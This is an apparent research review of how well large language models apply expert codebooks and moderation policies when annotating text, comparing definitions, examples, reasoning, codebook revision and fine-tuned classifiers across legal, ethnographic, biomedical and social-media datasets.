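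Models have similar trouble in anthropology with categories that a reader must infer. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. On the main set of 115 features, average F1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. The best models scored above 0.60 on features that ethnographers state outright, such as dancing or whether the ritual is a funeral. Scores were below 0.30 for psychological discomfort, levels of arousal and the ritual's form. The odds of detecting a feature correctly were 90% lower when it had several options instead of a yes or no.

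The models in that test received a description of each feature but no detailed codebook. A low score on arousal could mean either that they misread the rituals or that the description did not specify how much arousal counts as high.

### What coders learn in training

Human coders rarely work from the codebook alone. They practise on sample texts, compare answers and settle disputes, and some of what they decide never gets written down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* describes a case where the effect is measurable among human coders. The codebook divides statements about European Council summits into four types, such as claiming credit and shifting blame. The original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, while independent coders who used only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

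The two groups may have differed in other ways, so training may not explain the whole gap. But a model with only the published codebook in its prompt is in the same position as the second group, and an alpha of 0.43 among people suggests that many cases can't be decided from the text alone. Halterman and Keith warn of the same risk when an expert assigns reference labels using a definition kept "in their own head", because the model then has to match a rule that isn't in its prompt.

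*Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of such a distinction. It uses two styles of judicial reasoning described by the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. In the formal style, a judge applies a rule mechanically and leaves policy to the legislature. In the grand style, a judge treats the law as unfinished and considers its social, political and economic effects. For the study, four law students labeled 2,748 paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions as formal, grand or neither.

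The students had already taken relevant courses but still needed weeks of practice. Each week they labelled opinions, measured their agreement, discussed the paragraphs they disagreed about and revised the codebook. Agreement improved after the team added a decision chart that broke the judgement into a series of questions. The final alpha was 0.63.

Thalken and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the same material in three separate prompts, one with the codebook's definitions, one with its examples, and one with steps based on the decision chart. They compared it with LEGAL-BERT, a small model pretrained on legal texts, which they fine-tuned on the students' labels. The table shows F1 for each kind of paragraph, the plain average of the three, and the paper's reported macro F1.

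| Model and prompt | Grand | Formal | Neither | Plain average | Reported macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, definitions | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4, examples | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| LEGAL-BERT, fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Macro F1 is the plain average of the per-category F1 scores, so the last two columns should match. They do for LEGAL-BERT but not for GPT-4, possibly because GPT-4 occasionally produced some other label and the scoring software counted it as an extra category with an F1 of zero. On the scores for the three real categories, GPT-4 was still far behind the fine-tuned model, but the examples made almost no difference, whereas going by the reported figures, they doubled its score.

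With definitions alone, GPT-4 applied the formal category much too broadly. It found 81% of the formal paragraphs, but only 23% of the paragraphs it called formal were formal. The sample made this mistake easy to make because the researchers had deliberately included many paragraphs with words such as "dictionary" and "plain meaning", which often accompany formal reasoning but don't guarantee it.

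That result was for GPT-4 in 2023, and current models do much better on a related task. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to classify 220 Supreme Court opinions on 14 questions of legal philosophy. Three annotators with legal training agreed with each other on 69% of the labels, and the frontier models agreed with them almost as often. One question, whether the opinion leaned towards formalism or pragmatism, is close to Llewellyn's distinction and was among the five on which both people and models agreed most.

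That test defined each side in only one sentence, so the models must have learned most of what they needed in pretraining. Legal scholars have published a great deal about formalism, textualism and originalism, and much of it is probably in a large model's training data. The meaning a model learns for these labels in pretraining may therefore already be the specialist one. But the conventions a research team settles in its weekly meetings appear in no training text.

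The 2026 task is also easier in some ways. Its models read whole opinions, while GPT-4 read single paragraphs and had to set aside the two-thirds that involved neither style. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned about particular cases in pretraining, though their prompt told the models to ignore a justice's reputation.

Sometimes the missing knowledge isn't settled. For *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025), law students marked eight types of argument in 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. The guidelines drew on established theories of legal argument and included typical phrases, borderline examples and flowcharts. The project took more than 1,000 hours, including five weeks of training on over 60 decisions.

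Annotators' agreement was excellent on arguments from case law (alpha of about 0.95) and almost as high on references to legal scholarship. In the first and second halves of the annotation, alpha was 0.35 and 0.42 for arguments from a rule's place in the legal system, 0.20 and 0.21 for arguments from practical consequences, and 0.54 and 0.28 for arguments from the wording of the law. Koref and colleagues had tried better definitions, merged labels, more examples and repeated revision, but agreement on these three types improved only modestly. They considered most of the disagreements reasonable and concluded that the problem was the concepts rather than the guidelines.

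A senior expert chose the final label when the students disagreed. Even a model that applied the guidelines perfectly could miss many of these labels, since trained people who had discussed the guidelines for weeks could not predict them.

### Missing from the prompt, or present and unused

A low score doesn't show whether the prompt lacked the rule or the model failed to follow it. *When F1 Is Not Enough* proposes distinguishing these cases by reading five to ten texts for each common type of error and checking whether the written codebook gives a clear enough basis for a label. If the codebook clearly supports the reference label, the model made the mistake. If it supports the model's label, or if similar texts have different reference labels, the problem is in the reference labels. If the codebook is vague or contradictory but could be fixed without changing the concept, the codebook is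 at fault. The remaining cases need a rule that nobody has decided on yet.

This depends on the reviewer's judgement of what is clear. Someone who helped write the codebook tends to find it clearer than an outsider would, so the independent coders who reached 0.43 are a useful check. If people who know the field but not the project can apply the rule from the text alone, the prompt probably contains enough information, and a model that still fails isn't using it.

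A prompt can lack context as well as rules. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, annotators read the court's opinion and the dissent in the same case together. Every model agreed with the annotators more often when it also read the two together than when it read each opinion separately. The definitions stayed the same, and only the material for comparison changed.

In *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, Ringe (2026) asked models to recognise four traditional ways in which the German Federal Constitutional Court justifies its reading of a statute: by the wording, the statute's context among other provisions, the legislature's intent, or the purpose of the rule. Ringe took the definitions from the legal scholar Karl Larenz but had to leave out part of one. For Larenz, a consideration counts as the legislature's intent only if nobody challenged it during the deliberations.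 A court's decision hardly ever reveals that, so models could rarely have applied the full definition to the texts they were given.

An expert wrote the prompts, which contained the remaining criteria and worked examples, mostly excerpts from the court's decisions. Four models from 2026, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, averaged an F1 of 0.83 on arguments from wording, about 0.70 on legislative intent and on purpose, and 0.58 on arguments from context. Ringe traced many of the false positives to surface cues. The models tended to treat the word "Wortlaut" (wording) as a sign of an argument from wording, and a citation of any other provision as a sign of an argument from context. They also missed arguments from context that cited no second provision.

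One of the court's sentences shows why such cues fail. In it, the court notes that a section of the electoral law refers to a "redetermination" of the election result. This is an argument from context, because the court was using that section to explain the meaning of a different one. On its own, though, the sentence looks like an argument from wording, since it puts a single word in quotation marks. The prompts marked both the argument and the reading it was meant to support, so they contained the information needed to tell the difference.

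A single doctoral student assigned all the reference labels, so some of the answers counted as model errors may be defensible. The Czech students disagreed a good deal about arguments from wording, the type that Ringe's models classified best, and a second German annotator might also have disagreed with the first.

The ritual study is a cleaner test because two coders independently labelled part of it. They agreed almost perfectly on whether people sang together (kappa 0.92), so this must usually be clear from the texts. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached an F1 of 0.75. Kappa and F1 aren't directly comparable, but Goodall and colleagues conclude that the models fell short even where people reliably agreed. On synchronised dancing, the best model's F1 and the coders' kappa were both 0.79.

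Experts may also disagree about a text even when the codebook is complete and everyone follows it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, agreement between experts was 93% on texts that language models gave the same label and 60% on texts where the models' labels differed widely. Some of the texts that models get wrong at a fine boundary are therefore ones that specialists reading the same rules would also disagree about.

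## Do more examples, longer reasoning or a clearer codebook close the gap?

When a model mislabels texts near a fine boundary, a researcher can add more labelled examples to the prompt, choose the examples more carefully, have the model reason for longer, or rewrite the codebook. All of these have raised scores on held-out texts, which nobody used to build the prompt. But the score only measures agreement with the reference labels, so it rises whether a prompt explains the concept better or passes on the labellers' habits, including habits that the codebook doesn't mention.

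### Thousands of examples

In *Language Models for Text Classification*, Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024) found that small fine-tuned classifiers can outperform much larger models prompted with few or no examples. Across 16 datasets, they prompted models such as LLaMA 2, which has 7 billion weights, with either no examples or one per category. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has at most 354 million weights, on each dataset's training texts. The fine-tuned models had therefore seen far more labelled data, from 517 texts in the smallest dataset to 143,614 in the largest.

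Long context windows allow a fairer test, in which both methods get the same examples. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*. Three of their datasets have many narrow categories. TREC-fine sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, Banking-77 sorts customers' messages to a bank, and Clinic-150 sorts requests to a virtual assistant. They filled the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B with randomly chosen examples, up to 90,000 tokens, and tested it on 250 other texts at a time. In a second version, a search program picked the 30% of the examples whose wording best matched each test text. The table shows accuracy.

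| Dataset | Labels | Examples | Prompt with all examples | Prompt with best-matching 30% | Fine-tuned on the same examples | Fine-tuned on all training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-fine | 50 | 3,000 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 2,400 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

With the same examples, prompting beat fine-tuning on all three datasets. It led by 5 points on TREC-fine (about 60 examples per label), 10 points on Banking-77 (about 31) and 18 points on Clinic-150 (about 20). Fine-tuning caught up only when it could use the full training sets.

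Part of this lead may come from the label names. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a classification head, an added layer that outputs a category number, so the fine-tuned model could not use a name like "card_arrival". The prompted model could read the names and use what it already associated with them. Those associations would be a handicap for a category with a misleading name, such as "riot" in BFRS.

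An earlier test with Llama-2-7B and 800 to 1,000 examples gave lower scores, such as 0.76 on TREC-fine. The rise to 0.88 came with both more examples and a newer model, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

Two studies from 2026 found that extra examples help with classification. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of models with 7 to 14 billion weights rose steadily with more examples on Banking-77 and similar datasets. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on detecting illicit promotion, reports that sorting texts into several categories takes more examples than a yes-or-no decision. A Llama and a Mistral model improved almost in proportion to the number of examples, but a Gemma model failed to output a permitted label up to 59% of the time.

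Even with these results, teaching a model a new expert concept takes a lot of work. Three thousand examples is slightly more than the 2,748 paragraphs that four law students, after weeks of practice, labelled for Thalken and colleagues' project on judicial reasoning. If a team changes its definition, someone has to check all the examples again. The examples and the test texts also come from the same labelled collection, so the model gets credit for reproducing any quirk that the annotators applied consistently.

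### Examples chosen for each text

Before long context windows were common, a prompt couldn't hold even one example of each of 150 categories. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, got around this by building a different prompt for every text:

1. An embedding model turns the new text and every labelled example into vectors.
2. A program ranks the examples by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the new text's vector.
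3. The closest examples go into the prompt, with the most similar one last, next to the new text.
4. The language model writes a label, and the embedding model matches it to the nearest permitted name.

The language model's prompt includes only the categories that the search finds. With ten labelled examples per category to search, LLaMA-2-70B reached 92.1% on Banking-77, and a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the same 770 examples reached 88.4%. With five per category, LLaMA-2-70B scored 89.0% and DeBERTa 81.5%. On Clinic-150, with ten per category, they scored 98.2% and 95.1%. The order of the examples mattered for one smaller model, OPT-13B, which scored 85.7% on Banking-77 with the most similar example last and 73.6% with it first.

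Much of the accuracy came from the search for similar examples. Copying the label of the single most similar example, with no language model, gave 85.4% on Banking-77. Customers who ask where their card is tend to use the same words, so similar texts usually have the same label.

Retrieving similar examples fails when a category isn't about the subject of a text. In GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments sorted by emotion, copying the nearest example's label gave a macro F1 of only 0.11, and LLaMA-2-70B with retrieved examples reached 0.38. Results were especially poor for the "neutral" category. In one run, the test set had 1,605 neutral comments, but "neutral" was among the three most common labels in the retrieved examples only 9% of the time. Neutral comments have nothing in common except the lack of an emotion, so a search for similar texts has little to match on. Codebooks often have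 a category like this, such as "other" in BFRS.

Chung and colleagues tested both kinds of task by giving five models either the most similar or the least similar examples. The similar examples worked better on Banking-77. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, where each example came with a written-out solution, they did worse than either dissimilar or unselected examples. The researchers' explanation is that two problems can look alike but need different methods, so a similar example may show the model the wrong procedure.

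Expert categories probably fall between these extremes. Two news stories about a mob can share most of their words and still need different BFRS labels because police appear in only one. A search that returns only stories about mobs fighting each other would lead the model to label both "riot."

A researcher can instead look for examples near the boundary between the two most likely labels. The model first ranks the labels for the new text without any examples. The program then retrieves similar stories only from the top two categories, say "riot" and "violent political demonstration". It can also favour stories that the model mislabelled when it saw them alone, because the codebook and the everyday meaning are most likely to differ in those stories. But a correct answer also counts as an error when the reference label is wrong, so this method picks up annotators' mistakes too. Someone therefore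 has to check the chosen examples against the codebook.

### Definitions against examples

Hila and Hauser (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, compared definitions and examples directly. They asked ChatGPT to sort summaries of US Supreme Court cases into the 21 policy topics of the Comparative Agendas Project, which tracks what governments work on internationally. They tested each kind of prompt on 30 samples of 50 cases and compared the answers with the project's human labels.

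| Prompt | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Topic names only | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Names and labelled examples | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Names and short definitions | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with corrections | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Definitions and examples improved the score by about the same small amount, but the two prompts assigned the 21 topics in very different proportions, differing more than any other pair of prompts. Thalken and colleagues also found nearly equal scores for definitions and examples when they tested GPT-4 on judicial reasoning. Similar scores are not a reason to treat the two as interchangeable, since each may fix errors that the other leaves.

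The score of 0.78 in the last ChatGPT row can't be credited to step-by-step reasoning alone, because the researchers changed several things at once. ChatGPT had to name the parties in each case, identify the policy issue and then pick a topic. Before each test, the researchers also took it through three training cases, corrected its wrong answers with evidence from the text, and had it write rules of thumb for later cases. They told it to use "Law and Crime" only when no other topic clearly applied, because it had been choosing that topic too often. The score also isn't a clean held-out result, because the researchers kept refining the procedure until it reached their target for agreement, and they had earlier taken ChatGPT through the dataset in batches, showing it the correct labels after each one.

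The corrections show that the model was learning the project's labelling conventions. In one case, the government had taken over coal mines during a labour dispute, and a union was fined for defying a court order. ChatGPT chose "Labor". The researchers replied, "Good guess, but coal mines is the operative word", and it changed its answer to "Energy", the project's label. Hila and Hauser noticed that the project's coders also put all tax cases under "Macroeconomics" and usually put labour cases from the entertainment industry under "Culture". In another case, about who owned newly formed land on a beach in Washington State, the human label was "Civil Rights" and ChatGPT's was "Public Lands".

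Few readers would arrive at these labels from the topic names, so most of the gain probably came from teaching ChatGPT the coders' conventions. That helps a researcher who wants to extend the project's data to new cases, since the new labels will be consistent with the old ones. But for a researcher who wants to know which cases concern civil rights, the ordinary reading may be better, even though it scores lower.

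ChatGPT also became less precise over a long chat, beginning to fall back on more general topics somewhere between the 30th and 40th summary. Labelling fewer texts in each chat is an easy precaution.

### Longer reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the examples in a prompt can include reasoning too. Chung and colleagues tested whether more of these worked examples help. On mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, sometimes got worse with more worked examples, while models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, got steadily better. Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% with 16 worked examples to 73.1% with 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning of its own. With its reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% on the same 128 examples.

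These tasks had one provable answer or, in the detective stories, one intended answer. The classification datasets in the same study had no written-out reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show that explained examples would teach a model an expert's category. It does suggest trying them with a reasoning model, because a codebook's exclusion rule is a small procedure, and the label alone isn't enough to tell which step produced it.

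The order of worked examples mattered more as their number grew, the opposite of the pattern in plain classification. Ordering the examples so that each was conceptually close to the one before gained 3.8 points on average. A result from a single run with one arbitrary order may therefore be due to luck.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) gives more direct evidence, from a task with real annotation guidelines. Models had to mark every disease, chemical or other biomedical entity in abstracts of medical papers and give its type. An answer counted only if it marked exactly the same words as the human annotators had. With the annotators' guidelines in the prompt, GPT-5 scored an F1 of 0.73 on the NCBI Disease dataset at high reasoning effort and 0.69 at low effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.55 and its chat model 0.29. The setting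 with more reasoning scored higher for all three model families on all three datasets, by 0.01 to 0.26. Nobody tuned the prompt to the reference labels in this comparison, so the gain more likely comes from better use of the written rules.

### Rewriting the codebook

In Kim and colleagues' tests, giving the model the original guidelines made a much larger difference than any revision of them. On NCBI Disease, GPT-5 scored 0.46 with a short instruction and 0.73 with the full guidelines. On BC5CDR, a dataset of chemicals and diseases, the guidelines raised its score only from 0.80 to 0.85. This may be because BC5CDR has two types, "chemical" and "disease", which a model already understands. NCBI Disease splits diseases into types such as "SpecificDisease", "DiseaseClass" and "Modifier", and the names don't make the boundaries between them clear.

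The researchers then had each model improve the guidelines. The model annotated ten documents, and a program compared its answers with the reference labels and identified the most common type of error. The model described the pattern, turned it into a rule with a condition and an exception, and added the rule to the guidelines. The process repeated until the score on the ten documents stopped rising.

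In one run, GPT-5 skipped conditions that appeared in lists, as in a description of patients with anaemia and a rash. After the new rule required it to mark each item, errors of this type fell from seven to one on the ten documents. On 100 other documents, the revised guidelines raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 for every model and dataset. The gain was statistically reliable on all three datasets for Gemini but on none for DeepSeek. New rules also caused new errors, for example in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation".

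These rules fit the reference labels by design, since each was written in response to a disagreement with them. The gain on new documents suggests that at least some of the rules state conventions that the annotators followed but never wrote down. Ten documents are too few to contain most of these conventions, which probably limits what the method can achieve.

A more ambitious approach is to find out where the codebook is unclear and ask the experts. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with two education researchers who were labelling what tutors do in online mathematics lessons, using 29 kinds of tutoring move plus "none". Six models from different companies, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used the first version of the experts' codebook, from January 2026, to label 6,595 previously unlabelled tutor utterances. The team took strong disagreement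 among the models as a sign that the codebook might have a gap.

They measured disagreement by the entropy of the models' votes, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

D = −Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>c</sub> / log<sub>2</sub> n

Here p<sub>c</sub> is the share of the n models that chose label c. If all six models agree, D is 0. If they split evenly over two labels, D is 1/2.58, or 0.39. If they split evenly over three labels, D is 0.61, and if every model chooses a different label, D is 1.

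In the most successful version, a program selected ten contested utterances for each of 12 labels, drawing from those that at least one model had given that label. At each step it chose the utterance that added the most rival labels not yet covered, so that the ten examples covered as many of the label's boundaries as possible. The experts labelled these utterances and explained their reasons without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the codebook entries using the 120 labels and explanations.

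The team also tried asking the experts general questions about the rules, and having them edit a revision drafted by GPT-5.6 Sol. The six models then labeled 4,032 other utterances with each codebook, and the team compared the models' combined votes with the experts' labels. The table gives the best variant of each method.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy | Weighted F1, ten most contested labels |
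|---|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% | 0.30 |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% | 0.32 |
| Experts edit a model's revision | 0.9 hours | 53.7% | 0.35 |
| Experts answer questions about the rules | 3.0 hours | 60.5% | 0.53 |
| Experts label contested cases and give reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% | 0.57 |
| Experts' own version after six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% | 0.43 |

When a model revised the codebook without expert input, F1 rose only slightly and accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The model could identify utterances that fit two labels, but it had no information about which label the experts would choose. Having experts edit the model's draft helped little, perhaps because experts reading a plausible rule don't notice the cases it gets wrong.

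The comparison between three hours and 300 is less impressive than it looks, because the experts spent the three hours writing down judgements that had taken them months to form. The 300 hours are their estimate for the whole project, including all the labelling. By the time they explained the contested cases, they had finished the six months of work, worked through the other two methods and produced the 4,032 reference labels. The models never saw those labels, but the explanations came from people who had settled thousands of similar cases. The experiment doesn't show that a new team could write such explanations in its first week.

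The gain is therefore a better fit to two people's judgement, which was the project's goal. He and colleagues didn't test whether the revised codebook would lead other experts to the same labels. Even with the best codebook, the models' combined answers differed from the experts' on 35% of utterances.

Disagreement between models is also only a rough guide to gaps in a codebook, because a weak model disagrees with stronger ones regardless of what the codebook contains. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends dropping any model that agrees with human experts much less than the experts agree with each other.

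The audit in *When F1 Is Not Enough* treats the reference labels more cautiously, allowing a change to the codebook only when a reader traces most of the sampled errors to the same flaw in the written rules. In BFRS, the entry for "assassination" requires that the victim was deliberately targeted, but a clarification also applies the label whenever a body is found with bullet wounds. As a result, Llama-3.3-70B labeled unexplained killings as assassinations. The revised entry requires evidence of targeting, and the revised entry for "other" lists the conditions under which it applies.

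On 1,045 new texts, F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. F1 for "riot" also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, even though its codebook entry hadn't changed, because the model had previously put some riots under "other". Macro F1 over all 12 categories barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.734. Recall fell for government attacks on civilians, where the model had already been finding only a third of the cases.

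The auditors had reviewed that category and left it unchanged. In the reference labels, near-identical reports of security forces destroying the houses of suspected militants were coded sometimes as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on combatants. A more elaborate rule might have raised the score by reproducing this inconsistency, but it would have made the codebook worse.

Testing a narrow revision like this requires a held-out sample with enough texts from the category it affects. Suppose the revision corrects the model on a share p of the category's n texts and introduces no new errors. The improvement is p, with a standard error of about √(p/n), so the ratio of the two is about √(pn). For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level, that ratio has to be about 2.8, which makes pn about 8. If p is 8%, the test needs about 100 texts from the category.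 Many published codebook tests have far fewer than that in their rare categories.

Better wording for one model can be worse for another. The auditors also revised the codebook for statements about European summits. A clarification in it had led Llama to label any sentence about what Europe "should" do as merely descriptive, even when the sentence gave someone credit. Fixing this raised Llama's macro F1 on new texts from 0.65 to 0.68, but Gemma-4-31B didn't gain as much. A different revision, written to correct Gemma's errors, raised Gemma's F1 for "credit-sharing" by 0.04 and lowered Llama's by 0.03. The BFRS changes, however, helped both models. A change that helps only the model whose errors prompted it may just offset that model's particular errors, while one that also helps a second model is more likely to have fixed the rule itself. The auditors would still want people who had no part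 in the revision to apply both versions of the codebook, because two models can misinterpret a category in the same way.

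## How does a policy written in the prompt compare with a trained classifier?

Editing a prompt is much quicker than retraining a classifier, so prompting could suit social media platforms, whose written moderation policies are long and change often. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's.

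### Inferring the policy or reading it

The older kind of moderation classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled under a policy. OpenAI points out in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that such a classifier is never given the policy. It has to infer the rules from how the violating posts resemble each other and differ from the rest, so it may never learn an exception that few examples illustrate. However, it is fast and inexpensive to run.

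In the newer design, a model reads the policy and the post together each time it makes a decision. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models built for this, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and a smaller 20b version, both fine-tuned from its general-purpose gpt-oss models. They follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. The training was meant to teach it to apply whatever policy the prompt contains.

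OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the test results. In the main test, each prompt contained several policies, and a model scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. The other two columns give F1 on public datasets of harmful content.

| Model | Correct on every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
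|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46.3% can reflect high accuracy on each policy, because the model has to get every policy right at once. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten, and a model got each one right 93% of the time independently of the others, it would get all ten right 0.93<sup>10</sup>, or about 48%, of the time. On the same assumptions, the 32.5% for the untuned gpt-oss-120b corresponds to about 89% per policy. So the gap of nearly 14 points could come from a difference of only three or four points on each policy, which is similar to the gains on the public datasets.

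The two 120b models differ only in the extra training, so the gap between them measures how much that training adds to plain prompting. A researcher who sends a codebook to a general-purpose model is using something like the untuned version. But OpenAI doesn't say how closely the test policies resembled those it used in training, so some of the gain may come from the tuned model having seen similar policies.

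OpenAI also acknowledges, without giving figures, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. Its own products combine the two designs. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed policy. Even so, in some recent launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all the computing power.

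### Rules and past decisions on Bluesky

A prompt can convey a policy through its rules or through past decisions. In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues compared the two on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. A quarter were a random sample, and another quarter were posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled. The rest were unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets.

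Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions and extra rules for hard cases that they had worked out in a pilot. A third settled most of the disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the random posts to be unsafe, compared with 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had labelled and 34.6% of the similar posts it had not labelled.

The models received the policy at several levels of detail. The shortest prompt had one sentence for each category. Others added the reasons behind the policy, taken from Bluesky's community guidelines, or detailed rules on what each category covers. With only the short descriptions, the models flagged far more random posts than the researchers had. The detailed rules roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. The category "rude" shows why. Its short description covers "crude language", while the detailed version exempts swearing that doesn't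 attack a person or group, so swearing at a broken printer doesn't violate the policy, though it may be rude in the everyday sense.

For the comparison with past decisions, the researchers replaced the detailed rules with ten posts from each category that Bluesky had labelled, plus ten harmless ones. The table shows results on the random posts, using the full written policy and the best way of choosing examples. Gemma 4 is an open model with 31 billion weights.

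| System | Full policy: precision / recall / F1 | Examples: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.67 / 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 / 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.92 / 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.88 / 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own service | 1.00 / 0.12 / 0.22 | |

Only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so a single post changes recall by about four points. The difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is therefore too small to be meaningful, though Bluesky's recall of 0.12 is clearly lower than the models'. Even the best result would mean many mistakes on a real platform. Among a million random posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash would find about 18,000 of the 27,000 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 15,000 safe ones.

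Bluesky's service is a weak proxy for a good trained classifier. It labels images by applying fixed thresholds to scores from Hive, a commercial image classifier. For example, a score of at least 0.90 for sexual activity produces the label "porn". Human moderators assign "rude", "intolerance" and "threat". Hive wasn't trained on Bluesky's policy, and the high thresholds favour precision over recall. The study therefore doesn't test OpenAI's remark about classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labels.

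The models did best with typical examples, meaning the posts closest to the average for their category. They did worst with the past posts most similar to the one under review, although choosing similar examples usually helps with sorting by topic. Across ten models, the share of harmless random posts flagged was 13.6% with typical examples and 28.7% with similar ones, and many of the extra errors were posts wrongly labelled "rude". This may be because all the harmless examples came from the verified organisations, which rarely swear, so a post with harmless swearing would resemble the "rude" examples more than any of the harmless ones.

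Using examples instead of the full policy also made Gemma 4 about six and a half times slower, and multiplied the cost by 2.7 for Gemini and 32 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers didn't test the detailed rules and the examples together.

Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen3.5, also had to quote the rules behind their decisions. Each model cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules across all its decisions. When Gemma 4 labelled a post "rude" and Qwen3.5 called it safe, Gemma more often quoted the definition and Qwen the exception. Both were given the same policy, so giving a model the right text doesn't determine which part it applies.

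### Training a model to follow any policy

Some developers train a small model on many policies at once to combine the speed of a classifier with the flexibility of a prompt. Such a model may memorise the policies it has seen instead of learning to interpret policies. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes Contradictory Example Training, a method that aims to teach interpretation. The paper reports that a model trained this way, with 9 billion weights, matched or beat frontier models across seven kinds of harm.

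*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name, released in July 2026, that has 3 billion weights and answers one yes-or-no question about a text or image. Its 54.1 million training samples include many contrasting pairs, in which the same text appears with two different questions. For example, advice to set a house on fire while people sleep is labelled "yes" for a question about encouraging violence and "no" for one about a neighbouring category. A model can't get both right by learning only that the text is harmful.

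To test Shieldstral on unfamiliar policies, the researchers wrote 52 narrow categories with different names and boundaries from those in training. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is almost seven times larger and reasons at length before answering. On similar validation data, the base model never predicted a violation. Training on public datasets raised F1 to 61.1%, and adding pairs written by a language model raised it to 84.4%.

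Shieldstral did much worse in the Bluesky study. It flagged 34% of the random posts, and its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a general-purpose Mistral model with 24 billion weights. Part of the reason is that Majumdar and colleagues asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one per category, and flagged the post if any answer was yes. If each question had an independent 4% chance of a false alarm, 34% of harmless posts would trigger at least one. Shieldstral's own test had far more violations, so false alarms lowered its score less.

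Llama Guard 4, which Meta fine-tuned for its own fixed list of harms, adapted poorly to Bluesky's policy. Its F1 on the random posts was 0.14 with Meta's categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it came from, reached 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

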